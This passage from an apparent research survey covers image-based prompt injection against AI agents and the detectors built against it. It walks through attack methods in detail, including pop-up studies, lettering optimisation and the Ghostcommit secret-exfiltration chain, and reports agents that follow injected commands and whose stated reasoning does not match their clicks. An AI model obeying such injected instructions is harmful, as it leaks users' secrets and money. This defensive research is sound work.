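- CoTTA produced the same short answer in 79% of cases on Gemini 2.5 and 2% on Claude 4.5. The number of possible strings can't account for such a difference between models.

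Transfer also seems to depend on what the attacker optimises. Noise optimised to match one picture to another has transferred better than noise optimised to raise the probability of an output. Dong and colleagues found this difference on Bard, and Yang and colleagues found it on open models. It is plausible because different encoders have all learned to recognise a sheep, but nothing in their training would lead them to associate the same noise with a particular account number.

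The user's task is probably just as important. A model that describes a sheep in a picture of a street is still doing what the user asked, but with false evidence, whereas a model that pays a bill when the user asked for a date has abandoned the request or added to it. Commercial models often resist that step even when the instruction is clearly legible, and in the same test ordinary written instructions rarely got the three commercial models to make the tool call. CoTTA imitates a picture of such an instruction, so even a perfect imitation would probably work no better than the instruction itself.

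So CoTTA's failure on tool calls may be weak evidence about whether noise transfers. Visible text works far better when it asks the model to begin its answer with the call, and CoTTA could imitate a picture of that wording instead.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could start with documents where such wording, written as text in the image, already works on GPT-5.5. They could then add noise to a clean copy of each document, using the successful picture as the target. If the tool calls reappear, the earlier failures came largely from weak instructions. If they don't, the noise fails to reproduce something in the written text that influences the model.

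Researchers would test the effect of exact wording separately by keeping the model, the pictures and the user's request the same while targeting increasingly specific outputs: a false subject, a fixed sentence of five tokens, one of 20 tokens, a tool call with no arguments, and a tool call with an account number. If exactness is the obstacle, the call without arguments should work more often than the 20-token sentence. If the main obstacle is getting the model to leave the user's task, even the shortest call should fail, while a long false description should still succeed.

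In both tests, researchers should report how often the noise works on the surrogate models used to optimise it, and how often the faint letters work without the noise. Existing studies only partly include these controls. Researchers should also run caption attacks and tool-call attacks on the same version of each model. At present, the best evidence for transfer and the best evidence against it come from different attacks and pictures, and mostly from different models.

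## What have injected images made agents and robots do?

A chatbot's user can ignore a strange answer, but an agent's software carries out the model's commands to click a button, send an email or delete a file, often before anyone has read them. This is how hidden text in a picture led to an email containing the user's calendar data in the Gemini CLI demonstration described earlier.

The agent also acts with its user's permissions. Chaikin and Sahib warn that if someone is signed in to a bank or email account, just asking an AI browser to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

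Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTypo*, write the agent's work as a loop:

[r_t, a_t] = f(P, o_{t−1}, R_{t−1}, A_{t−1}),

where P is the user's request, o_{t−1} is the agent's latest view of the page, such as a screenshot, and R_{t−1} and A_{t−1} are its earlier reasoning and actions. From these, the model f produces the next piece of reasoning r_t and the next action a_t. The action changes the page, the agent takes another screenshot, and the loop starts again. One misread image can therefore affect many later steps. It may send the agent to a page that the attacker controls, and the agent's own reasoning about the image stays in its input.

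### Reading, repeating and acting

A model can read a payload without acting on it, and it can start the attacker's task without finishing it. The chance of harm is roughly

P(harm) = P(reads) × P(acts, if it reads) × P(finishes, if it acts).

Suppose a model reads the payload 90% of the time, acts on it in 20% of those cases, and completes 70% of the tasks it starts. The attack then causes harm in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 12.6% of cases, but a study that counts only reading would report 90%. The ratio between reading and harm can be even larger in practice. In the scaling experiment described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in about two thirds of runs and acted on it in 4%.

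Many studies count an attack as successful if the payload appears in the model's answer. In an agent, repeating the payload is harmless if it only warns the user, but it can also help the attack. Some agents have a model caption each picture and then put the caption in the prompt, so the payload reaches the agent as typed text, which models are generally more likely to obey.

### Pop-ups that agents click

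Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested whether agents close or ignore pop-ups, as people learn to do. Their pop-ups had a headline to attract the agent's attention, an instruction to click on a particular spot, and a fake "OK" button. For agents that also read a text description of the screen, they added matching alt text. A real attacker could place such a pop-up on the screen by buying advertising space or emailing a clickable picture.

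GPT-4o normally wrote the pop-up's headline as a short summary of the user's request. If the user had asked to change a name in a browser profile, the pop-up appeared to be about changing that name. This made clicking look like a step in the task, but a real attacker would rarely know the request.

The tests used 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena. Some agents worked from screenshots alone. Others also received numbered labels on the screen's buttons and links, plus an accessibility tree, which is a text list of the elements on the screen. The researchers inserted a pop-up at every step where there was room for one. The table gives the percentage of those steps at which the agent clicked the pop-up.

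| Model | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, labels and text | VisualWebArena, labels and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 93.3 | 91.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.8 | 91.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0 | 88.7 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 100.0 | 95.3 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.0 | 94.8 | 76.8 |

The average was 86%. The test software ignored the clicks, so the experiment shows that the agents could be diverted but not what damage would follow. On OSWorld, the wasted steps alone greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. No agent completed more than 10% of the tasks with pop-ups, compared with between 6% and 58% without them.

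To find out what made the agents click, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the pop-up at a time. They used GPT-4 Turbo for OSWorld and GPT-4o for VisualWebArena:

| Content of the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, labels and text | VisualWebArena, labels and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Fake virus warning | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Guess at the request, based on the screen | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
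| Nothing | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The agents almost never clicked on blank pop-ups, so they were responding to the words and not to the box itself. An attacker who didn't know the user's request could still succeed very often with a virus warning against the agent that used only screenshots, but hardly ever on VisualWebArena. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text helped the agents that also received the warning as alt text to resist it.

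Specifying the exact spot to click also mattered. When the instruction was just to click "here", the screenshot agent clicked on the pop-up in only 11.3% of steps. It probably had trouble working out where "here" was, since the agents with numbered labels still clicked in 72.8% and 58.4% of steps. A newer agent that locates things on a screen more accurately would not have this protection.

Even a low rate per step can add up over a long task, and an attacker needs only one click if it installs malware. In one variant, the agent received a warning about pop-ups at every step. It clicked on them in 10.4% of steps, but at least once in 44% of tasks.

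The agents' written reasoning didn't always mention the pop-up. In one case, an agent on Delta Air Lines' website reasoned correctly that it should click the departure city field. But the command it then wrote used the coordinates from the pop-up, so a person who read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

### From the first click to the finished theft

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examined the consequences of attacks. Its 306 test pages imitated Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and a messaging service. The attacker's instructions appeared in a pop-up advertisement on the first three, and in an email or a chat message on the others. The text was easy for a person to see, but the researchers assumed that the user had handed over the task and wasn't watching.

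The attacker didn't know the user's request, which makes the test more realistic than the main pop-up experiment. The attacker's instructions were, for example, to find a file with bank details and upload it, delete files, or send messages. In 54.9% of the tests, the attacker wanted both to steal private information and to change something on the user's system.

Computer-use agents took 219 of the tests. They ran on Anthropic's framework, with access to files and a command line inside an isolated container. Browser agents took the other 87, with access to a Google Drive account set up for the experiment. For most of the agents, the table shows how often they attempted the attacker's task and how often they completed it, as percentages.

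| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Browser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
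| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

The results for the browser agents are weak evidence about the effect of images, because the injected text was also in the pages' HTML, which those agents could read directly. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, attempted the attacker's task in every test on three of the sites, so it must have got the instructions from the HTML. The other browser agents could have done the same.

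The computer-use agents worked from screenshots, so their results are the better evidence for injection through images. The older Claude model was more cautious on the sites with pop-ups. On Booking.com it identified the attack and declined to act in 64.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models did badly with chat messages and emails, recognising fewer than 16% of the attacks on the email pages.

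The two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are not good evidence that reading screenshots is safer than reading HTML, because Anthropic's framework had its own layer of protection and the two kinds of agent took different tests. The order was also reversed on Messenger, where the model attempted the attacker's task in 59.0% of the computer-use tests and 23.3% of the browser tests.

Some attacks failed because the agent wasn't capable enough to carry them out. GPT-4o, also run as a browser agent, attempted the attacker's task in 94.7% of the BBC tests but completed it in 49.1%. UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, followed injected instructions but couldn't finish the tasks. An unfinished attack can still do damage, for example if the agent uploads a private file but fails to delete the original. As agents get better at long tasks, they are more likely to complete the attacks they attempt,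 unless they have also learned to refuse.

Cao and colleagues also found that the user's request made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.67% of the time when the user asked it to reply to harmless emails, but 16.67% of the time when the user asked for a summary of them. An agent that is already sending replies may treat one more message as part of the job, whereas a summary doesn't require sending any.

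This could also explain why the computer-use agents rarely fell for the pop-ups on the BBC pages, where the user wanted a news summary. It isn't the whole explanation, since the browser agents nearly always attempted the attacker's task on those pages. The position of the injection had no consistent effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable when the malicious message came late in the task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable when it came early.

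Three language models judged by majority vote whether each attack had been attempted or completed. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions, so judging errors can't explain differences as large as these. The age of the models tested is a bigger limitation, because GPT-5 was the newest and several generations have followed it.

### Lettering in a product picture

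A seller on a shopping site can upload any product picture but usually can't put a pop-up on the page. Li and colleagues tested attacks through uploaded images on copies of a classified-ads site, an online shop and Reddit. In some of their 77 tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to report false information, such as a wrong price or email address. In others, the attacker wanted it to take an action, such as making a purchase or posting a negative comment.

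Their program is ATPI, mentioned earlier, which searches for the best position and appearance of the lettering. It doesn't try the picture on the agent during this search. It asks several other VLMs to describe the picture and its text, and compares their captions with the payload. The program then minimises

L = −(1/n) Σ sim(P, C_i) + λ D, summed over i = 1, …, n,

where P is the payload, C_i the caption from the i-th of n models, and sim their similarity in meaning. D is a measure of how different the altered picture looks from the original, based on a network trained to imitate human judgments. With λ set to 10, as in the main experiments, a change that adds 0.01 to D is worthwhile only if it increases the average similarity by more than 0.1.

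A second system, AgentTypo-pro, also rewrites the payload. A language model proposes a wording, another scores the agent's response, and a third turns successful changes into general strategies for later attacks. One strategy is to word false contact details like ordinary page text instead of a command.

The agents ran on older models. The table compares AgentTypo-pro with AgentAttack, the optimised-noise method by Wu, Shah and colleagues that Chen and colleagues call ARE. An attack counted as successful only if it worked in three separate trials, a stricter standard than most studies use. All figures are percentages.

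| Model | Noise in the image | Lettering in the image | Lettering, plus injected page text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 22 | 44 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 45 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 43 | 73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14 | 31 | 52 |

Lettering succeeded about two to three times as often as noise. The advantage was largest when the attacker needed exact text. Lettering got the agent to report the attacker's email address in 65% of cases, and noise never did. Lettering got it to report a wrong colour, which needs less precision, in 42% of cases, compared with 14% for noise. Noise also failed to produce exact strings in the earlier results on tool calls.

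Li and colleagues report a success rate of zero for three other attacks in the image-only setting. Those attacks only inject text into the page's code or its text description, so they could not have worked in that setting, and their scores are not evidence that lettering is better.

AgentTypo-pro's rewriting seems to have added nothing when the attacker could change only the image. ATPI with the original wording succeeded in 32% to 45% of cases, depending on the model, and its average across the five models was 40%, the same as AgentTypo-pro's image-only average. The rewriting helped mainly when the attacker could also inject text into the page description. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by contrast, Chen and colleagues' search for better wording accounted for nearly all of the success. Perhaps attacks on the newer models need persuasive wording as well as the legible text that was enough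 for the older ones, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

The agents in these tests captioned every picture on the page and added the captions to their text input, so the payload could reach the model twice, in the screenshot and in the caption. ATPI is well suited to such agents because it searches for lettering that other models will repeat in their captions. Li and colleagues report no test without captions, so it isn't clear how much of the 40% came from the picture itself.

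They suggest that developers have protected agents mainly against text, leaving images as the weaker channel, because attacks were least effective against an agent that received only text. But the more vulnerable agents received the payload in both image and text, so the comparison doesn't show that the image was the weaker channel. *Reading Between the Pixels* compared the two directly and found the opposite on two commercial models, with attacks in typed text about five times as effective as attacks in images on GPT-4o and about twice as effective on Claude. The two were about equally effective on Qwen3-VL and Mistral.

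Li and colleagues acknowledge that lettering also has to be fairly conspicuous to succeed often. A shopper who looked at the product picture might well notice it, so the attack depends on the shopper leaving the agent to look at the pictures.

### Ghostcommit and the image nobody opened

In software projects, the people who check changes often skip the pictures. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City used this in an attack called Ghostcommit, which they disclosed on 11 July 2026. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how it works:

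1. The attacker submits a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code. It includes a file called AGENTS.md, where projects keep their coding rules for AI agents, and a PNG image.
2. AGENTS.md refers to the image for some of the rules. The malicious instructions are only in the image.
3. Human reviewers see the image listed as a binary file and typically don't open it. The AI reviewers Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit don't check images by default. The project accepts the change.
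4. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to write an ordinary piece of software. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the image and follows the instructions.
5. The agent copies the contents of the project's .env file, which usually holds passwords and access keys, into the new code as a list of whole numbers.
6. When the developer publishes the code, the attacker turns the numbers back into text.

The last conversion is simple because computers already store letters as numbers. The word "key" becomes 107, 101, 121. Programs that search code for leaked passwords look for text that resembles a password and don't convert lists of numbers back into letters.

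The developer's request and the attacker's instructions don't conflict here, because the agent can write the software correctly and still include the numbers as if they were a project convention. The image also gains authority from AGENTS.md, which the agent treats as guidance from the project's owners. In the OpenClaw test described earlier, the attacker similarly tried to get a sentence into a file that the agent trusts.

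The image hides the part of the attack that would look malicious, but AGENTS.md still needs visible text to point the agent to the image. A careful reviewer could ask why coding rules are in a picture.

According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the result depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Claude Sonnet read the image and copied the secrets when it ran in Cursor and Antigravity. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, it read the same instructions but refused, stating that leaking secrets would be inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested, while Cursor and Antigravity leaked secrets with several.

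NSFOCUS concludes that a tool's built-in security limits matter more than the model's training. But the model itself refused in Claude Code, presumably influenced by the tool's system prompt and the way the tool presents project files. The comparison shows that a test of a model in one tool can't be relied on for another. Neither NSFOCUS nor Malwarebytes reports how often each combination of model and tool leaked secrets, so it is unclear how reliable the refusals are.

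Chattopadhyay and Ediga also looked at 6,480 pull requests from the previous 90 days in 300 of the most active public projects. NSFOCUS reports that 73% of the accepted changes had no substantive review by a person or a program. This suggests that a malicious image could easily get through, though the figure doesn't separate maintainers' own changes, which they often accept without review, from strangers' changes, which they may check more closely.

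Ghostcommit was a proof of concept, and the researchers attacked their own set-up. The same is true of InkJect, the attack described earlier from IT-Online's report, which DeepKeep announced in the same month. InkJect's targets were newer than the models in most of the agent studies, but the announcement gave no success rates, so it shows only that the attack worked at least some of the time. DeepKeep also sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

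### Printed instructions for robots and vehicles

A robot, drone or car with a VLM can read any text in its camera's view, so an attacker can use a printed sign in the right place instead of uploading a file. The text has to stay legible as the camera moves, and *Reading Between the Pixels* lists angle, lighting and distance as conditions that can change what such a system reads. Large printed letters withstand these changes much better than faint optimised noise does.

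Some physical attacks only mislead a model about its surroundings. Li and colleagues describe SceneTAP (2025) as a method for adding misleading text that looks natural in its scene, and note that it has also been used in real surroundings. Such text is closer to the "iPod" note on the apple than to an instruction, but it can still be dangerous because a vehicle that misjudges what is in front of it may take the wrong action.

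CHAI (2025), by Burbano and colleagues, is a more direct form of prompt injection. It searches for wordings on signs that make a VLM give a vehicle the wrong command. They tested it on systems for emergency drone landings, autonomous driving and tracking objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. The test with the real vehicle included the camera, the lighting and the printed sign, which a test on image files leaves out. It doesn't show that the same sign would control a commercial car, which may combine several sensors and use separate software for braking and steering.

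*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* also describes attacks that put written instructions on physical objects. Such studies often measure whether the model gives the wrong answer or plan. Whether a machine then moves depends on how the rest of its software uses that plan, just as the harm from clicking a pop-up depends on what happens after the click.

Zhang and colleagues expect robots to have the same weakness as their computer agents, because many physical distractions may be missing from the training data. They suggest training agents to ignore such distractions, much as companies train employees to recognise phishing emails. A robot's mistakes can be harder to undo than a browser agent's because they can cause collisions.

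### Text in medical images

Medical images often carry text, such as a patient number or scanner settings, so a few extra words don't necessarily look out of place. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann and colleagues (2025) used this to attack Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. In 594 attacks, they tried to make the models give harmful answers about medical images, such as ones that left out a visible lesion. All four models were vulnerable. Some of the added text was too faint for people to notice easily.

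These models had no tools, so the harm depended on what a doctor or another program would do with the answer. A doctor who examines the scan can catch the mistake. If a hospital used the model to decide which scans doctors see first, a false report of a healthy organ could delay treatment without anyone looking at the image. The attacker would also have to alter the scan before the model received it, which is harder in a hospital's own archive than on a public website.

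### Have attackers used images outside laboratories?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a criminal using an image to inject instructions into an AI agent. The attacks on commercial products described so far, including those on Comet, Gemini CLI and the coding tools, were all demonstrations by researchers or security companies. The optimised patches that made agents run malicious programs worked only in test environments.

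Prompt injection now occurs outside the laboratory. Google and Forcepoint, a security company, published scans of the web for injected instructions in 2026, and a study of GitHub followed in November. These studies mostly concern text, so they can't show how common malicious images are. A program that searches the code of web pages for suspicious sentences will miss one that exists only as pixels, just as the AI reviewers missed the image in Ghostcommit.

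Attackers may also have little reason to use images yet. Text is easier to write, test and change, and many agents read a page's HTML or a project's files. An image is more useful when a filter checks the text, reviewers don't open pictures, or the agent works only from screenshots.

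## How well can injected images be detected?

A detector inspects an image, or the model's answer to it, and flags the image if it finds signs of an attack. Its detection rate is the share of malicious images it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless images it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates, because a program that flags every image has a perfect detection rate.

### Visible text

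Current software has little trouble finding ordinary printed words. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested whether VLMs could extract instructions written over images, and most detected more than 80% of them. Deciding which instructions are attacks is harder, because ordinary documents also contain instructions, such as to sign and return a form, click a button or pay an invoice. A request to pay a certain account may be legitimate on one invoice and fraudulent on another with identical wording, depending on who wrote it and what the user wanted. OCR can't determine either.

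Treating all such text as hostile would make many products useless. The same study therefore tests agents with helpful signs as well as misleading ones. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which deals with wearable cameras, uses a language model to score each piece of text that OCR finds, so that only suspicious text triggers a response.

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,022 malicious images and 948 harmless ones to test how well five image detectors catch attacks on web agents. The simplest detector was GPT-4o with a prompt asking whether the image was malicious. The table shows the percentage of images flagged by GPT-4o and the percentage flagged by at least one of the five detectors.

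| Images | GPT-4o | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious posts (WASP) | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Pop-ups, emails and messages (VPI-Bench) | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Injected form fields (EIA) | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Pop-ups (Zhang, Yu and Yang) | 75.5 | 84.7 |
| Optimised noise in a product picture (VWA-Adv) | 3.0 | 28.9 |
| Screenshots of pages with those pictures | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Optimised noise across a web page (WebInject) | 0.0 | 12.8 |
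| Harmless pictures | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Harmless screenshots | 0.3 | 16.8 |

GPT-4o did well on visible text and raised only two false alarms. But the harmless images came from ordinary web pages, and forms, signs and payment requests might well produce more false alarms. Detection also depends heavily on the model, since LLaVA-1.5 flagged nothing when used in the same way.

A screenshot can reveal injections that the text alone doesn't. Given the injected text, five text detectors together caught only 1.4% of the pop-ups, whereas GPT-4o caught three quarters of them in screenshots. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the visible change in the page's layout.

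### Faint, slanted and tiny text

Document OCR programs are designed for dark, level lines of text of a reasonable size. An attacker can use text that these programs miss but a VLM still reads, such as the slanted text in the InkJect attack. No published test seems to compare document OCR with current VLMs on hidden instructions, so the size of this gap is unknown.

OCR can read some text that people miss. *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (2021) hid short texts in pictures in nearly the same colour as their surroundings. In 90% of these images, people with limited viewing time missed the text but Google Cloud Vision's OCR read it. When the letters were very small and exactly matched the sampled background colour, both people and the OCR missed the text in nearly all of the images.

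A scanner can improve its chances with contrast stretching. It finds the darkest value a and the lightest value b in an area, then spreads the values between them over the full range:

v′ = 255 × (v − a) / (b − a).

For letters with a pixel value of 250 on a white background of 255, a is 250 and b is 255. The letters become 0 and the background stays at 255, so the contrast ratio rises from 1.04:1 to 21:1.

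A photograph usually covers the full brightness range already, so the scanner has to stretch the contrast of small areas separately. If the letters differ from the background by d and the texture varies by σ, stretching multiplies both by the same factor and leaves d/σ unchanged. Stretching helps OCR software that ignores faint edges, but it can't recover letters that are lost in the texture.

The scanner should also examine each colour separately, because Brave's light blue text on yellow would nearly disappear in a greyscale copy. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for agents that work from screenshots, reverses the contrast to recover text and is about eight times as fast as prompting GPT-4o.

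The defender can have an advantage against tiny text. Models can read smaller letters in smaller images, so a scanner that cuts a large image into tiles can find text too small for the model to read in the whole image. But a square image 8000 pixels wide needs at least 64 tiles of 1024 × 1024 pixels, and the tiles should overlap so that they don't cut a sentence in half. The scanner must also check the resized version that the model will receive, because a scaling attack may leave no legible text in the original. One way to do this is to compare the image at several sizes, as ScaleGuard does.

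Nagaraja and colleagues point out that defenders benefit from the attacker's trade-off between visibility and reliability. Text that the target model reads easily should also be easier for a scanner to read, provided the scanner reads as well as the target.

### Scanners that can be attacked

Using a VLM as the scanner narrows the gap in reading ability, but it gives the attacker a second model to inject. The attacker can include hidden text that tells the scanner the image is safe. A developer can limit the damage by giving the scanner no tools and accepting only a yes or no answer, but the attacker may still make it give the wrong one.

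VLMs can also transcribe text inaccurately. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five open VLMs with two traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered individual characters, every VLM's transcript differed more from the printed text than either traditional system's did. That tendency might help a scanner recognise a deliberately misspelled command, but it also makes the transcript a less reliable record of what the image contains.

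Traditional OCR can also be attacked. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) showed that small changes to images of printed text could make OCR software read chosen words as their opposites, while people still read the original words. An attacker could in principle use the same method to make a command look harmless to an OCR scanner, but the target VLM would still have to be able to read the command in the same image.

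### Instructions without words

Some images convey instructions without words, so OCR finds no text for a keyword filter to search. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, from 2025, demonstrates picture puzzles in which a printer, a waving person and a globe stand for a program that prints "hello world". In another, a cat and a document stand for the Unix command "cat", which displays a file.

A second article from the same year, NVIDIA's *How Hackers Exploit AI’s Problem-Solving Instincts*, uses a sliding puzzle with scrambled letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro rearranged them into an instruction to delete a file, chose a file called secrets.txt from the project folder and deleted it. OCR could read every letter, but not in an order that a filter would recognise.

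NVIDIA rates the difficulty of detecting such puzzles as very high, and that of detecting hidden text prompts as low to medium. The article reports no detection rates, so these ratings are judgements. It also gives no success rate for the attack, which it describes as a proof of concept. Gemini's printed reasoning shows that it treated the puzzle as the user's own request, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how often a puzzle would divert a model from another task.

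A vision-language model could scan images for puzzles by describing any instructions they might contain. It would have to be about as good at solving puzzles as the target model, and it would use a similar amount of computing power on every image, including millions with no puzzle in them. For this reason, NVIDIA recommends checking the actions that a model proposes, whatever image led to them.

### Transparency and metadata

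Checks on an image file can be exact because a program can list all the information in it. For example, Xia and Chen's transparency detector compares the stored colours with how the image looks on different backgrounds.

Many harmless logos also look different on different backgrounds, so that trait alone doesn't show that an image is an attack. Flattening every image before the user sees it removes the need to tell attacks from harmless images.

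A program can list every metadata field, but judging the intent of a caption is still a problem. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes a related difficulty with documents. A complete check has to cover both the embedded text and the rendered page, because a scanner that reads only the embedded text can miss words that appear on the page, and one that relies only on OCR can miss text hidden in the file.

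### Looking for optimised noise

Optimised noise has no words or file fields to inspect, so many detectors test how it affects the model. *JailGuard* (2023), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, relies on the fragility of many attacks:

1. Make eight altered copies of the image by rotating it, blurring it or reducing the number of colours.
2. Give each copy to the model with the user's request.
3. Convert the answers to vectors and measure how much they differ.
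4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Eight copies of a clean dog photo should produce similar descriptions. If the photo carries fragile noise, some copies should still produce the attacker's answer while others produce a normal one.

JailGuard detected 353 of 400 attack images (88.25%) and wrongly flagged 124 of 600 harmless ones (about 21%). Of its 477 alarms, 74% were correct. These figures may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers chose the alterations and the threshold using 70% of the same data.

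In the test by Liu and colleagues, JailGuard caught only 6.8% of malicious images, with 4.5% false alarms. This probably understates what it can do, because they ran it on the old open model MiniGPT-4, with a request to describe the image, while the attackers had prepared their images for other models. The check can't detect an image that has no effect on MiniGPT-4. *JailGuard* recommends running the check on the model that needs protection.

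The other detectors in that test did not solve the problem either. At least one of the five raised an alarm on 12% to 13% of screenshots with optimised noise, but on 16.8% of harmless screenshots.

Noise that survives alterations to the image is a more basic problem for consistency checks. The moving patches made by Bailey and colleagues, for example, survived compression and changes of position. If all eight altered copies of an image produce the attacker's answer, the check finds no inconsistency. It can also wrongly flag clean documents, since blurring or rotation may make small print unreadable and change a correct answer.

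*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the model instead. For each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, it compares the image's data with averages from clean images. It then finds the directions in which the data are most unusual and checks whether the model's answer depends on them.

In the first check, the program removes those directions and recalculates the probability of each token in the answer. It then averages the drop in log-probability over the three tokens that lose the most. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the drop is log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, whereas a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives only 0.4. In the second check, the program replaces the user's question with unrelated ones, such as one about the capital of France. If the answer remains likely whatever the question is, it probably comes from the image. A high score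 on either check raises an alarm.

On the development data, AVERT flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of clean answers. The tests covered four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. AVERT needs the model's internal data, so a company that uses a closed model through an API can't run it. The attacks all used optimised noise, so the results don't show how AVERT would handle a legible command.

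### What human reviewers miss

A reviewer can spot visible text by opening the image and looking for instructions, but must also know what the user asked for. With Ghostcommit, the reviewers typically didn't open the image. A reviewer who suspects faint text may find it by magnifying the image and increasing the contrast.

To detect scaling or transparency attacks, a reviewer needs to see the pixels that the model receives, because inspecting a different version of the image more closely doesn't help. To detect injections in metadata, they need a list of the fields. Symbols are easy to see, but a reviewer may take them for decoration. Even a reviewer who notices the grain of optimised noise can't tell from it what the model will do.

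### When almost every image is harmless

Suppose a service receives a million images a day and one in 100,000 is malicious. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9 or 10 of the 10 malicious images. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of malicious images, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here the result is 0.00095, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, a day's alarms would take more than 80 hours to review.

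For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Existing tests are far too small to show that a detector achieves this. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. WAInjectBench has 948 harmless images, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a rate of 0.3%, or some 3,000 false alarms a day. To demonstrate a rate of one in 105,000, researchers would need to test more than 300,000 harmless images without a false alarm.

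Checking many parts of a page makes a false alarm more likely. Liu and colleagues calculate that a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for each piece of text becomes 15.5% for a page with an average of 6.7 pieces, if the errors are independent.

Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms but can also remove most detections. When a majority of the five image detectors had to agree, no harmless image triggered an alarm, but the detectors caught only 1.2% of the attacks.

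A detector is more useful where attacks are more likely. Suppose a service runs the detector only when an image from a stranger is followed by an attempt to send money, and one in 100 of those cases is malicious. The same detector's alarms would then be right 49% of the time. The amount of work each alarm creates matters too. AVERT has the model answer again without the suspicious directions, which takes much less work than having a person investigate.

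### After attackers adapt

All these calculations assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed that this assumption is unsafe for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, where they defeated all ten detectors they examined.

Two of the detectors were trained on examples of attacks. On pictures of handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of the images made by an attacker who didn't know about the detectors. On small colour photographs, they could catch 70% only by also wrongly flagging 40% of unaltered images. Carlini and Wagner then optimised images to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. On the digits, this worked every time against both detectors, with pixel changes only about 10% larger than in the attack that ignored them.

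Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness in defences for language models. They attacked four filters that look for injected text, using an automated search that received each filter's verdict and confidence score. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Many successful injections looked like routine business notes, such as a policy requiring the deletion of a temporary file. The filters couldn't block such notes without flagging many harmless ones.

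These were text attacks, but a scanner that passes OCR output to a text filter has the same weaknesses as the filter. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues rewrote malicious posts to remove explicit commands, and the detection rate of a GPT-4o text filter fell from 70% to 36%.

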